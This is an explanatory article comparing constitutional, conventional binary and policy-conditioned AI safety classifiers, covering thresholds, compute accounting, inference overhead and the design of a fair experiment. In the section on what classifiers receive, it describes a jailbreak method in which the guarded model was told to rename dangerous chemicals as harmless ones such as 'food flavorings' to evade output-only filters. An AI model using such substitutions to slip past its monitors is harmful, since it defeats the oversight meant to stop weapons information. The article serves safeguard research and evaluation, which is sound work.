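# Constitutional and binary safety classifiers compared at matched compute

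## What is being compared when a constitutional filter is set against a binary one?

A safety classifier is a model that screens the requests people send to an AI system, the system's answers, or both, and flags whatever its operator wants to stop. A second, usually larger model, called the guarded model, writes the answers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training can fail. A jailbreak is a prompt or strategy that gets a model to give content its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are crude, such as the very long prompts and text in odd capitals that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions. A classifier gives the operator a second check that does not depend on the guarded model's own refusals.

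Most recent safety classifiers are language models. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Meta's classifier of the same name by fine-tuning a general model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's own staff had labelled.

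### What the classifier receives, and how a score becomes a block

An input classifier receives only the user's prompt and an output classifier receives only the answer, so the two can give different results on the same conversation. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The answer counts as criminal planning even though the question is fine.

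*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier filters that exploited a weakness of judging an answer alone. Attackers told the guarded model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, so that reagents became "food flavorings". Anyone who read only the answer would have found little wrong with it. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it. It checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens while the guarded model is still producing it.

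A classifier computes a score for the text it receives. Llama Guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), built at Anthropic, produces a new score at every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks a text x when its score s(x) > τ. Anthropic's design cuts the answer off as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

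A classifier's true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold τ can raise both rates and cannot reduce either. Because the true-positive rate depends on the threshold, developers usually calibrate τ so that the classifier flags a set share of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

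A target that low makes sense because harmful requests are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI. At that rate, a million prompts contain about 400 real cases. A classifier that caught all of them but had a 1% false-positive rate would also flag nearly 10,000 harmless prompts, or about 25 for each real case.

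### Where the written rules enter

Nearly every serious classifier, constitutional or conventional, starts from a written policy. The two designs differ in who or what applies that policy, and when.

For a conventional binary classifier, people apply the policy. Markov and colleagues defined five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), with subcategories by severity, and gave annotators detailed instructions. They held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They then trained the classifier on the annotators' labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common and how they differ from the rest.

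A constitutional classifier is trained on synthetic prompts and answers that a language model generates from a constitution. The constitution is a list of natural-language rules that define which content is restricted and which is permitted, and the generated examples cover all the listed classes. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The name comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that uses a list of principles to train the assistant itself.

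A policy-conditioned classifier applies the policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly downloadable models, takes a policy and a text and returns a judgement of the text under that policy, along with its reasoning. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes the training goal as reasoning from whatever policy the developer provides, so no particular policy is intended to be built in. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, policies of about 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best in early tests, and the model processes the policy in addition to the text it judges.

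| Design | Input at run time | What a change of rule requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional binary | The text to judge | New or corrected labels, then retraining | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
| Constitutional | The text to judge, sometimes with a short task description | An edit to the constitution, new synthetic examples, then retraining | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers |
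| Policy-conditioned | The text to judge and the written policy | An edit to the policy | gpt-oss-safeguard |

### One question, three filters

Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never store next to bleach, and why?" This is a household-safety question, but a good answer mentions toxic gas, which brings the exchange close to what a chemical weapons filter is meant to block.

How a conventional classifier handles a text depends on how similar training examples were labelled. If most training texts that mention both household chemicals and poisonous gas are labelled "harmful", the classifier may learn to flag the combination itself. Markov and colleagues found this kind of error with hate speech. Their model tended to flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were undesired content. The error can occur even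 when every example is labelled correctly, as these were.

The constitutional design can be examined directly, since Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons constitution. Its harmless half lists the safe handling and storage of everyday chemicals, and the composition of common cleaning products. A language model given those lines will generate many questions like the one about bleach, all labelled harmless, while the harmful half yields questions about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The classifier's training data should therefore include similar cases with the right label. But the classifier does not receive the constitution as input when it judges a question, so if the synthetic examples happened to miss this kind of question, the line in the constitution would not help.

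A policy-conditioned classifier does have the list. If an operator's policy lists storage advice as safe, the operator can expect the model to apply that line directly, provided the model interprets it correctly. Another operator might set a different boundary. A sample policy in the user guide, written for services used by teenagers, permits explanations of why an activity is dangerous but prohibits instructions for doing it. Under that policy, the bleach question should pass too, but a follow-up asking for quantities should not.

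"Harmful" therefore has meaning for a classifier only under some policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label one set of images under five written policies, and the share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. The harmless half of Anthropic's constitution includes creating a bomb and planning an assassination, because Sharma and colleagues wanted this classifier to catch only chemical weapons. On a general-purpose test set, every bomb request the classifier let through would count as a miss, even though its developers intended it to let those requests through.

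### The verdict is binary in every design

A constitutional filter can answer yes or no just as a binary one does, although the phrase "constitutional against binary" suggests that it gives some richer judgement. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict a single label, harmful or not, and Cunningham and colleagues write the label for a whole exchange as y ∈ {0, 1}. A policy-conditioned classifier can also give a binary answer. The guide to gpt-oss-safeguard offers developers an instruction to return one character, 0 or 1, although it warns that this makes little use of the model's reasoning. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail in general as a function that maps content to 0 (reject) or 1 (accept), a definition broad enough to cover moderation services, trained classifiers and checks that reason.

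Conventional classifiers, for their part, often return more than a verdict. OpenAI's moderation model has eight outputs, one for each category it tracks, and Llama Guard names the categories a text violates. When Inan and colleagues wanted a single score from services that return one score per category, they took the highest:

ŷ = max(ŷ₁, ŷ₂, …, ŷₙ)

where ŷ₁ to ŷₙ are the scores for the n harmful categories. Going from many categories to one verdict is thus a single step of arithmetic, and it has nothing to do with whether a constitution was involved.

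The designs differ in the source of their decision boundary, the line a classifier draws between texts it flags and texts it lets pass. One design learns the boundary from examples that people labelled, another learns it from examples that a language model generated from written rules, and the third relies on the model's interpretation of the rules at the moment of use. Sharma and colleagues expect the written rules to help because spelling out both the harmful and the harmless categories should give more finely graded training data near the boundary. A fair experiment could show this hypothesis to be false.

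Some early evidence points the other way. Synthetic examples alone do not make a classifier constitutional, and Markov and colleagues had already used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate text for rare categories such as self-harm. Small, curated batches helped, but a batch twice the size of their human-labelled data made the classifier worse. Each text in that larger batch took its label from what the prompt had asked for or from the labels of the examples in the prompt, which is close to the constitutional recipe. They suspected that label noise caused the decline, and that synthetic data helps mainly when human labels are scarce. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and Anthropic filters its generated examples, so the result may not carry over. It does show that the quality of the generated examples matters as much as the rules behind them.

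The designs also overlap more than the table suggests. At run time, Anthropic's input classifier receives a fixed prompt with a general instruction to flag information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons and attempts to teach the assistant a cipher. The prompt doesn't include the constitution's detailed lists. As one of their baselines, Sharma and colleagues gave the same prompt to an ordinary language model without fine-tuning it, which is in effect a policy-conditioned classifier with a very short policy.

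The term "rule-based" is also confusing. In computer security it often means a filter that searches for particular words or patterns. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, uses the term this way. It classes keyword detectors as "rule-based" guardrails and finds that trained classifiers handle new attacks better. A constitution is a list of rules in the ordinary sense, written in sentences, and the system does not match text against it. A keyword filter set to stop "bleach" near "gas" would let the storage question through but block a good answer that warned of toxic gas from bleach, and it would miss an attacker who called both substances food flavorings. Constitutional classifiers are trained classifiers, so the survey's finding against rule-based guardrails is not evidence against them.

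### From fixed taxonomies to written policies

The moderation classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 takes the fixed-taxonomy approach, in which the developer chooses the categories before training and users cannot change them. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues objected that existing tools were rigid in this way and that none of them separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in an assistant's answer. Their model, Llama Guard, had six harm categories of its own, but it received them in its prompt, so a developer could substitute others. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers followed in January 2025 and gpt-oss-safeguard that October. By then, OpenAI had been using an internal version of the same approach, which it calls Safety Reasoner.

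Llama Guard is hard to place in this sequence. Inan and colleagues present it as adaptable, and tested it on OpenAI's moderation data using a summary score on which 1 is perfect. It scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. Piao and colleagues instead count Llama Guard among the fixed taxonomies, because an operator can switch categories off but must retrain it for any structural change, and OpenAI's guide calls it "prebaked". Both descriptions are partly right. The policy is in the prompt, but the small gain from swapping in OpenAI's category names suggests that the training labels settled most of what Llama Guard does. A study that uses Llama Guard as its "binary" baseline is therefore testing a hybrid, with a policy in its prompt that the experimenters may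 or may not have adapted to the test.

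## What must be held equal for compute to count as matched?

When compute is matched, each classifier gets the same budget. Researchers can measure that budget in arithmetic operations, seconds or dollars, and classifiers that match in one unit can differ widely in another. They also have to decide which compute to count. A policy-conditioned classifier reads its policy at every exchange, whereas the developers of a constitutional classifier generate its synthetic examples before deployment. A budget that covers only running the classifier leaves out the compute used to generate those examples.

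The table lists the main uses of compute. P is the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in some designs is only a fraction of its total parameters.

| Cost | Approximate size | Conventional binary | Constitutional | Policy-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the exchange | 2 × P × tokens | Every exchange | Every exchange | Every exchange |
| Reading the policy | 2 × P × policy tokens, far less with caching | None | None, or a short task description | Every exchange |
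| Reasoning | 2 × P × reasoning tokens | Usually none | Usually none | Often, at every exchange |
| Training | 6 × P × training tokens | At each policy change | At each policy change | Once, for all policies |
| Synthetic data | 2 × the generator's P × tokens | Optional | At each policy change | Optional |
| Human labour | Hours or dollars | Labelling examples | Writing and revising the constitution | Writing and revising the policy |

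### What one exchange costs to screen

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. For a classifier with P parameters and an exchange of T tokens, this gives

operations per exchange ≈ 2 × P × T

Cunningham and colleagues use this rule to show how little compute is needed for a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. They estimate that a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, while a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000, roughly 21,000 times fewer.

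The rule omits the compute a model uses to relate each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a typical eight-billion-parameter design, with 32 layers each 4,096 numbers wide, this adds less than 1% to the estimate at 500 tokens but nearly a third at 19,000. The rule is therefore good enough for short exchanges but understates the compute needed to screen long documents.

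An eight-billion-parameter classifier needs 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations to read a 500-token exchange. Adding a 2,000-token policy to the prompt raises the input to 2,500 tokens and the compute to 4 × 10¹³ operations, which is enough for a 40-billion-parameter classifier to read the exchange without a policy. So if an experimenter compares two eight-billion-parameter models and gives only one of them this policy, the models match in size, but the one with the policy uses five times as much compute.

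Operators have some control over how much compute this takes. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, well above the length it found to work best. In the example above, a 500-token policy would double the operations, and a 10,000-token policy would multiply them by 21. An operator with five 500-token policies can put them all in one prompt, so that the classifier reads 3,000 tokens, or run it once for each policy, so that it reads 5,000. The single prompt takes less compute, but OpenAI found that each added policy slightly reduced accuracy.

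The policy is the same for every exchange, so if it comes first in the prompt, the system can process it once, cache the resulting activations and reuse them. The classifier then does little more than the original 8 × 10¹² operations per exchange. This saves compute only if another exchange arrives before the cache expires. On Anthropic's price list, writing to a cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price if it lasts five minutes and 2 times if it lasts an hour. A filter on a busy service would rarely have to rebuild its cache, but one that handles a single exchange a day would gain nothing from caching.

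Caching also matters for classifiers without a policy. Suppose an exchange classifier checks a 500-token prompt, then checks the exchange again after every 50 tokens of a 500-token answer. It would process 8,250 tokens if it started afresh at each check, but only 1,000 if it cached its earlier computation. Cunningham and colleagues rely on caching to limit the compute their exchange classifier uses. A baseline without caching would appear to need about eight times as much compute, for reasons unrelated to its training.

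### Operations and waiting time

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. For our eight-billion-parameter classifier, a reasoning trace of 250 tokens takes only 4 × 10¹² operations, half as many as reading the exchange. But a model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, while it has to produce new tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it.

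Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and reads 3.2 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory. Reading the 500-token exchange takes about 0.02 seconds. For every new token, the chip has to fetch all the parameters again, which come to 16 billion bytes at two bytes each. That takes 0.005 seconds, so 250 tokens take 1.25 seconds. The trace needs half as many operations as the reading and takes about 60 times as long. The operator can process many users' traces together, so that one fetch serves them all, and this keeps the cost per exchange down. Each user still has to wait. (A later section covers the delays that researchers have measured.)

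Latency limits can also affect a classifier's accuracy. Sharma and colleagues require a practical safeguard to keep the delay before the first token short and to stream the answer as the model writes it. They tested two output classifier designs and chose the less accurate one because it made token-by-token screening simpler. A conventional classifier that could wait for the whole answer would have an advantage over theirs even if both used the same number of operations.

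Reasoning also makes the amount of compute vary from one exchange to the next. OpenAI's model has three reasoning settings (low, medium and high), and the company advises developers to avoid capping output length if they can. A compute budget for such a classifier should therefore state both an average and a maximum. Otherwise the classifier could stay within its average while using many times that amount on difficult cases, which are often the ones a robustness test contains.

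### Costs that come before the first exchange

To make synthetic examples, Sharma and colleagues use one model to write the queries and answers and a prompted model to remove any accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks. Most of these steps run a language model, and the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues report for their system doesn't include the compute this takes.

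Dividing these costs by the number of exchanges they serve puts them on the same footing as running costs:

cost per exchange = one-off cost / number of exchanges + running cost

Suppose a developer trains the eight-billion-parameter classifier for one pass over a million synthetic examples of 500 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter, so this run takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A 70-billion-parameter generator needs 7 × 10¹⁹ operations to write the examples and another 7 × 10¹⁹ to read them again for filtering. The total is 1.64 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly six-sevenths of which are used to generate and filter the data.

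Spread over a million exchanges, the one-off compute adds 1.64 × 10¹⁴ operations to each, about 20 times the running compute per exchange. Spread over a billion exchanges, it adds 2%. Total running compute equals the one-off compute at about 20 million exchanges.

A conventional classifier of the same size, trained once on as many examples as Llama Guard (about 10,500), would need 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations if those examples also averaged 500 tokens. That is about 650 times fewer, but it doesn't count the human work of labelling the examples. Annotators' time can't be converted into operations, so a comparison that includes labelling has to measure both in money.

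The "one-off" compute is needed again whenever the developer retrains, so the formula should count only the exchanges screened before the next retraining. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the constitution and training again. Every such round adds to the total compute. With a policy-conditioned classifier, the same correction takes only some staff time and perhaps a test run.

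Some of the compute used to prepare a classifier is easy to overlook. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built takes almost no compute to run, but its training labels came from a much larger constitutional classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Training that classifier and running it over the examples also took compute. Leaving this out may not matter much here, since labels from the ordinary synthetic pipeline worked about as well. The probe also needed only about a quarter of the available training data and did not improve with more. Pretraining, the long first stage that produces a general language model, cancels out when both classifiers start from the same base model.

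### Rebuilding the 23.7% overhead

Inference overhead is the classifier's running cost as a percentage of the guarded model's running cost. Sharma and colleagues calculated it by applying Anthropic's prices for outside developers to average token counts. They sampled 1,000 inputs and outputs from traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens.

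The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Both classifiers were fine-tuned versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic's price list gives at $0.80 and $4. Between them they read the whole exchange once, and the input classifier also produces one token. For a million exchanges, the costs are:

guarded model: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 = $67,074

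classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 + 1 × $4 = $15,948

The ratio is 23.8%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the published figure. The same method gives the compute used by the study's prompted baselines, which were all copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only instructions, one also had 32 worked examples, and one wrote out its reasoning first, which took 483 tokens on average across input and output.

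| Classifiers | Cost per million exchanges | Overhead by price | Overhead by operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional, Claude 3.5 Haiku | $15,948 | 23.8% | Depends on unpublished model sizes |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | $59,820 | 89% | 100% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32 examples | $59,820 | 89% | 100% |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | $67,035 | 100% | 102% |

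Sharma and colleagues assumed that the system had cached the 32 examples, and they counted cached text as free. But Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price to read cached text. If the examples averaged 500 tokens each, including this charge would raise that classifier's overhead from 89% to about 103%.

About 97% of the constitutional classifiers' cost comes from reading the user's input, since the average input in the sample was 32 times as long as the answer. If inputs and outputs were each 500 tokens long, the classifiers' overhead would fall to 8.9%, because output, which is priced at five times the rate of input, would make up more of the guarded model's bill. The overhead would also fall, to 4.8%, if the classifiers screened the original traffic for Claude Opus 4, which costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Overheads published in different studies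 are therefore not directly comparable. A matched experiment should state its budget in absolute terms, along with the lengths of the inputs and outputs.

### Why price is an imperfect proxy for compute

Researchers outside Anthropic may compare prices because the company doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so they can't count the models' operations. But companies also set prices for commercial reasons. Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, reported that the model launched in November 2024 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, four times the price of Claude 3 Haiku, and quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence". A month later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* announced a lower price of $0.80 and $4.

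If the classifiers had done exactly the same work, the overhead in Sharma and colleagues' study would have been 29.7% at the November price and 7.4% at the price of Claude 3 Haiku.

The December announcement also offered a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that ran up to 60% faster on different chips. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a quarter more than the standard version of the same model. The gap is much wider in a later Anthropic price list, *Claude Model Pricing*, where one model costs $2.50 per million input tokens if the customer can wait for a batch to finish and $30 in fast mode.

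Discounts for cached text have changed as well. Anthropic still charges 10% of the input price to read from a cache for most models, but it charges 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Reading the 2,000-token policy from a cache adds the price of 200 input tokens to the 500-token exchange at the 10% rate, and 50 at the 2.5% rate. The cost of a policy-conditioned classifier relative to a fixed one therefore depends partly on which model the experimenter chose and when.

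Still, prices can reflect how efficiently a model uses hardware, which operation counts leave out. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on every model in its price list, which is consistent with hardware being used less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time. The next table compares each addition with reading the 500-token exchange alone. The times assume the hypothetical chip described above, and the prices use Anthropic's ratios.

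| Addition | Operations | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token policy, uncached | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 2,000-token policy, cached | Close to 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 times | Close to 0 |
| 250 tokens of reasoning | 0.5 times | 2.5 times | About 60 times |

Reasoning adds few operations but so much latency that matching on latency leaves hardly any room for it. The policy adds a similar load in all three units, which depends mainly on caching. It is sensible to match the unit that limits the operator in practice and to report the other two.

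### Three rules for matching

**Equal inference compute** is the simplest rule. Each classifier may use the same amount of compute per exchange, and resources used before deployment are ignored. This suits a service with heavy traffic and a stable policy, where those one-off resources are negligible per exchange. But the rule doesn't control for training data. Sharma and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers on subsets of their data and found that more data made them substantially more robust, even though the underlying model was the same. A constitutional classifier could therefore do better at equal inference compute because its developers had generated more examples than anyone could afford to label.

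The rule also requires equally good engineering on both sides. Cunningham and colleagues cut the compute used by their exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4 when they moved to a cascade, in which one classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second that uses more compute. Their updated second classifier, run alone, used a third as much compute as the old one, which they attribute largely to improvements in how they ran the model. The cascade therefore accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. If they had compared the new cascade with a conventional classifier on the old software, most of the apparent advantage would have come from the newer software.

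**Equal total cost** includes preparation, so which classifier is cheaper depends on traffic. Suppose a trained classifier costs $50,000 to prepare and then reads 500 tokens per exchange at $0.80 per million. A policy-conditioned classifier at the same token price costs nothing to prepare but also reads a 2,000-token policy for each exchange. Without caching, the trained classifier becomes cheaper after about 31 million exchanges. If caching cuts the cost of reading the policy to a tenth, the break-even point rises to about 310 million, which an operator who rewrites the policy every few months might never reach. This rule suits small services and changing policies, but the experimenter must put a price on labelling, which varies with the material's difficulty and the annotators' expertise.

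Comparing the designs across a range of compute budgets avoids having to choose just one. The experimenter builds each design at several sizes, sets every version to the same false-positive rate, and plots the true-positive rate against compute. One curve may lie above the other throughout, or the curves may cross, in which case the better design depends on the budget. A comparison at a single budget can't show whether they cross.

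Existing work covers only parts of a matched-compute comparison. Sharma and colleagues tested constitutional classifiers built from models of five sizes, with the amount of training data fixed, and found that robustness rose with size. They also gave a prompted classifier increasing numbers of examples, which generally helped but lengthened the prompt proportionally. These experiments have different horizontal axes, model size and number of examples, and neither includes a conventional classifier trained on human labels. Cunningham and colleagues plotted robustness against compute, but all their systems were trained on constitutional data. A full comparison would take a lot of resources because each point on each curve needs its own classifier and threshold.

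### When a cheaper winner settles the matter

Compute doesn't have to be matched exactly when the better classifier uses less of it, because a budget is an upper limit and that classifier would also fit within its rival's larger budget. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the constitutional classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifiers, added the fewest refusals on ordinary traffic and took the least compute to run. Allowing them another 65 percentage points of overhead, to match the rival with the lowest overhead, could not have reversed the result. If the system that used more compute had won, the extra compute might have explained its win.

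The argument works only if the winning system is at least as good in every respect that matters to the operator. Cunningham and colleagues' final system used 3.5% of the compute of their last-generation system and refused less production traffic, and human testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per thousand attempts. It also used less compute than their earlier two-stage cascade and was harder to break, but it refused 0.050% of production traffic, compared with the cascade's 0.036%. An operator would have to weigh the extra refusals against the compute saved, or compare the systems at the same refusal rate.

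Preparation costs and response time can also change the comparison. By the prices above, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers save about 4.4 cents per exchange compared with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet that has only instructions. If training them had cost $100,000, the prompted classifier would still have been cheaper in total for the first 2.3 million exchanges. An eight-billion-parameter classifier that reasons for 250 tokens uses less than a third of the operations of a 40-billion-parameter classifier that answers at once, but on the hypothetical chip it takes about 1.27 seconds instead of 0.1. Even if it caught more jailbreaks, a service that needs an answer within half a second couldn't use it.

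## How should a fair experiment be set up?

To find out whether written rules make a classifier more robust, an experimenter needs classifiers that differ in their rules and in as little else as possible. Sharma and colleagues compared their constitutional classifiers with an unguarded model and with prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those comparisons tested the constitution together with a capable model to write the training examples, a large amount of data and extensive augmentation (translated, paraphrased or disguised copies of the examples). Any of these could account for part of the benefit.

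### Five classifiers to compare

Medical researchers call each treatment in a trial an arm. This experiment needs five.

| Arm | Training data | Policy in the prompt at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Texts that people labelled, using the constitution as their guide | No |
| Bare instruction | Synthetic texts that a model wrote from a one-sentence definition of harm | No |
| Constitution | Synthetic texts that the same model wrote from the full constitution | No |
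| Policy in prompt | None specific to this policy | Yes |
| Constitution plus policy | The constitution arm's data | Yes |

The main comparison is between the constitution and bare-instruction arms because it shows what detailed rules add to the training data. Comparing the bare-instruction and human-label arms shows what changes when a language model replaces people as the source of examples. The last arm shows whether giving a classifier the policy still helps after it has learned from that policy.

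The experimenter should run every arm at several compute levels, under one of the matching rules described earlier. Budgets of 2, 8 and 32 trillion operations per 500-token exchange allow classifiers of 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Without caching, the two arms with a 500-token policy in the prompt would have to use models half those sizes.

The constitution-plus-policy arm also needs varied prompts. If every training example comes with the same policy, the classifier can learn to ignore it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier that applies policies supplied at run time, pairs each training text with several descriptions of the relevant policy and some of other policies. Without something similar, this arm might behave like the constitution arm while using more compute.

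### Why the bare-instruction arm is the key control

Training a smaller model on a larger model's output is called distillation, and it can transfer much of the larger model's knowledge. A model that writes examples of harmful and harmless chemistry questions can already distinguish between them to some extent. A classifier trained on those examples may learn this distinction with or without a constitution.

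Suppose the human-label classifier catches 70% of jailbreaks and the constitution classifier catches 90% at the same false-positive rate. The bare-instruction classifier is needed to tell how much of that 20-point difference comes from the rules. If it caught 72%, the rules would account for 18 points, but if it caught 88%, they would account for only 2, and an operator could skip most of the work of writing a constitution.

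There is reason to expect constitutional and binary classifiers to differ. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for generating training data from policies, just asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces examples that reflect the model's own alignment rather than the target policy. That should matter most when the policy is unusual. For instance, Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution treats bomb-making as harmless, which few models would do unprompted.

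The bare instruction used to generate data for the binary classifier has to name the subject. If it is only "harmful or not", the generator will write about bombs, scams and forged documents, and the classifier will score poorly on a test confined to chemical weapons. A fairer instruction would define harm in one sentence as help with chemical weapons. Both arms should also use the same generator, the same number of examples and the same filters.

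A constitution also works as a list of topics. Anthropic's lists about 40 kinds of harmless chemistry, from fireworks to soap, and a generator that goes through such a list will produce more varied text than one given a single sentence. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, warn that without such guidance a model's output tends to cluster around typical responses. So if the constitution arm wins, the reason could be more varied text. If the budget allows, a sixth arm could give the generator the constitution's topics without saying which are permitted. If that arm did as well as the constitution arm, the advantage would come mostly from the topics, and the rules about them would add little.

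A result from a different problem shows why this control matters. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, trained a classifier to spot safety steps that a coding agent had left undone, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of customer records. To produce the training data, one model wrote templates specifying a task, its safety requirements and the steps to be missed, and then models wrote agent records to fit the templates. The trained classifier identified exactly the right omissions in 21.67% of cases, compared with 10% for the best of 14 existing models. The existing models hadn't trained on the classifier's 40,000 examples, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the templates from the benefit of training on examples of the task. Separating the two would require another classifier trained on the same number of records written without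 templates.

### What else could explain a difference

Research teams often improve several things at once, which is sensible when they want a better product. Sharma and colleagues built their second system from a different model than their first, wrote a new constitution with an explicit harmless half, chose better training settings, and used more data and more kinds of augmentation. The second system did better, but we can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible.

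Some studies isolate individual factors. Piao and colleagues trained one version of their image classifier on the same data as a rival, so only the training method differed. *DynaGuard* (2025), on a classifier for user-defined policies, reports separate tests of its reasoning component and its synthetic policy data. A fair experiment on constitutions needs to isolate at least six factors in this way.

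The choice of starting checkpoint, the saved version of a model from which training begins, matters even between versions of the same model. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping the data and settings fixed. The classifier that started from the version with only pretraining performed best. They suspect that safety training had taught the other versions a broader definition of harm, which conflicted with the narrow one they were trying to teach.

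This creates a problem for the policy-in-prompt arm, which needs a model that can already follow instructions. Giving every arm the instruction-trained version would solve that but might weaken the others. It is probably best to train the other four arms from both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions and report both sets of results.

People can label perhaps 10,000 texts in the time it takes a model to write a million. The experimenter should therefore first compare the arms at 10,000 examples each, to test the quality of the examples. The synthetic arms should then use as many examples as their budget allows, to test the practical advantage of having more.

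Human-labelled data can differ from synthetic data in who wrote the texts as well as in who labelled them. Having the annotators label a sample of the synthetic texts, and the language model label a sample of the human ones, would separate these two effects. All the trained arms should also get the same pool of ordinary harmless conversations. When Sharma and colleagues tested a classifier without the harmless half of the constitution, they left out the synthetic examples generated from that half and kept only a fixed pool of benign text. Robustness fell, but part of the fall may have come from losing examples near the boundary rather than from losing the rules that produced them. Replacing those examples with harmless ones generated from a bare instruction would have tested this.

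Every trained arm should augment its training texts with the same kinds of translations, paraphrases and disguises. Otherwise a classifier may do well because it has seen a particular disguise before. If human-labelled texts are left unchanged while synthetic ones appear in ten versions, the experiment partly tests augmentation.

Both arms should use the same definition of harm, because a classifier that has to recognise only chemical weapons has an easier task than one that covers fourteen kinds of harm. Off-the-shelf moderation models are poor substitutes for the human-label arm because their developers trained them on a broader definition. Building that arm from scratch costs more, but the annotators can then work from the same constitution as the generator.

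All the arms should see the same text, including any standing instructions, whether they classify the prompt, the answer or the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues think the task description in their input classifier's prompt may be one reason it outperformed a version that produced a score directly. A short description of harm in one arm's prompt would give that arm some of the benefit of a run-time policy.

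Researchers tend to spend more time tuning the method they are proposing. It would help to give each arm the same fixed allowance, say 20 trial runs and 40 hours of staff time. The allowance should cover revisions to the constitution, extra rounds of labelling and rewording of the run-time policy, since all three can fix mistakes found in development. The team should make these changes using a separate development set and not look at the test set until the end.

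### Who decides what counts as harmful in the test?

If the people who wrote the constitution also label the test set, the constitution arm has an advantage, because its training examples and the test labels come from the same document. Test labels from the annotators who labelled the training data would similarly favour the human-label arm, by rewarding the classifier for learning those annotators' habits.

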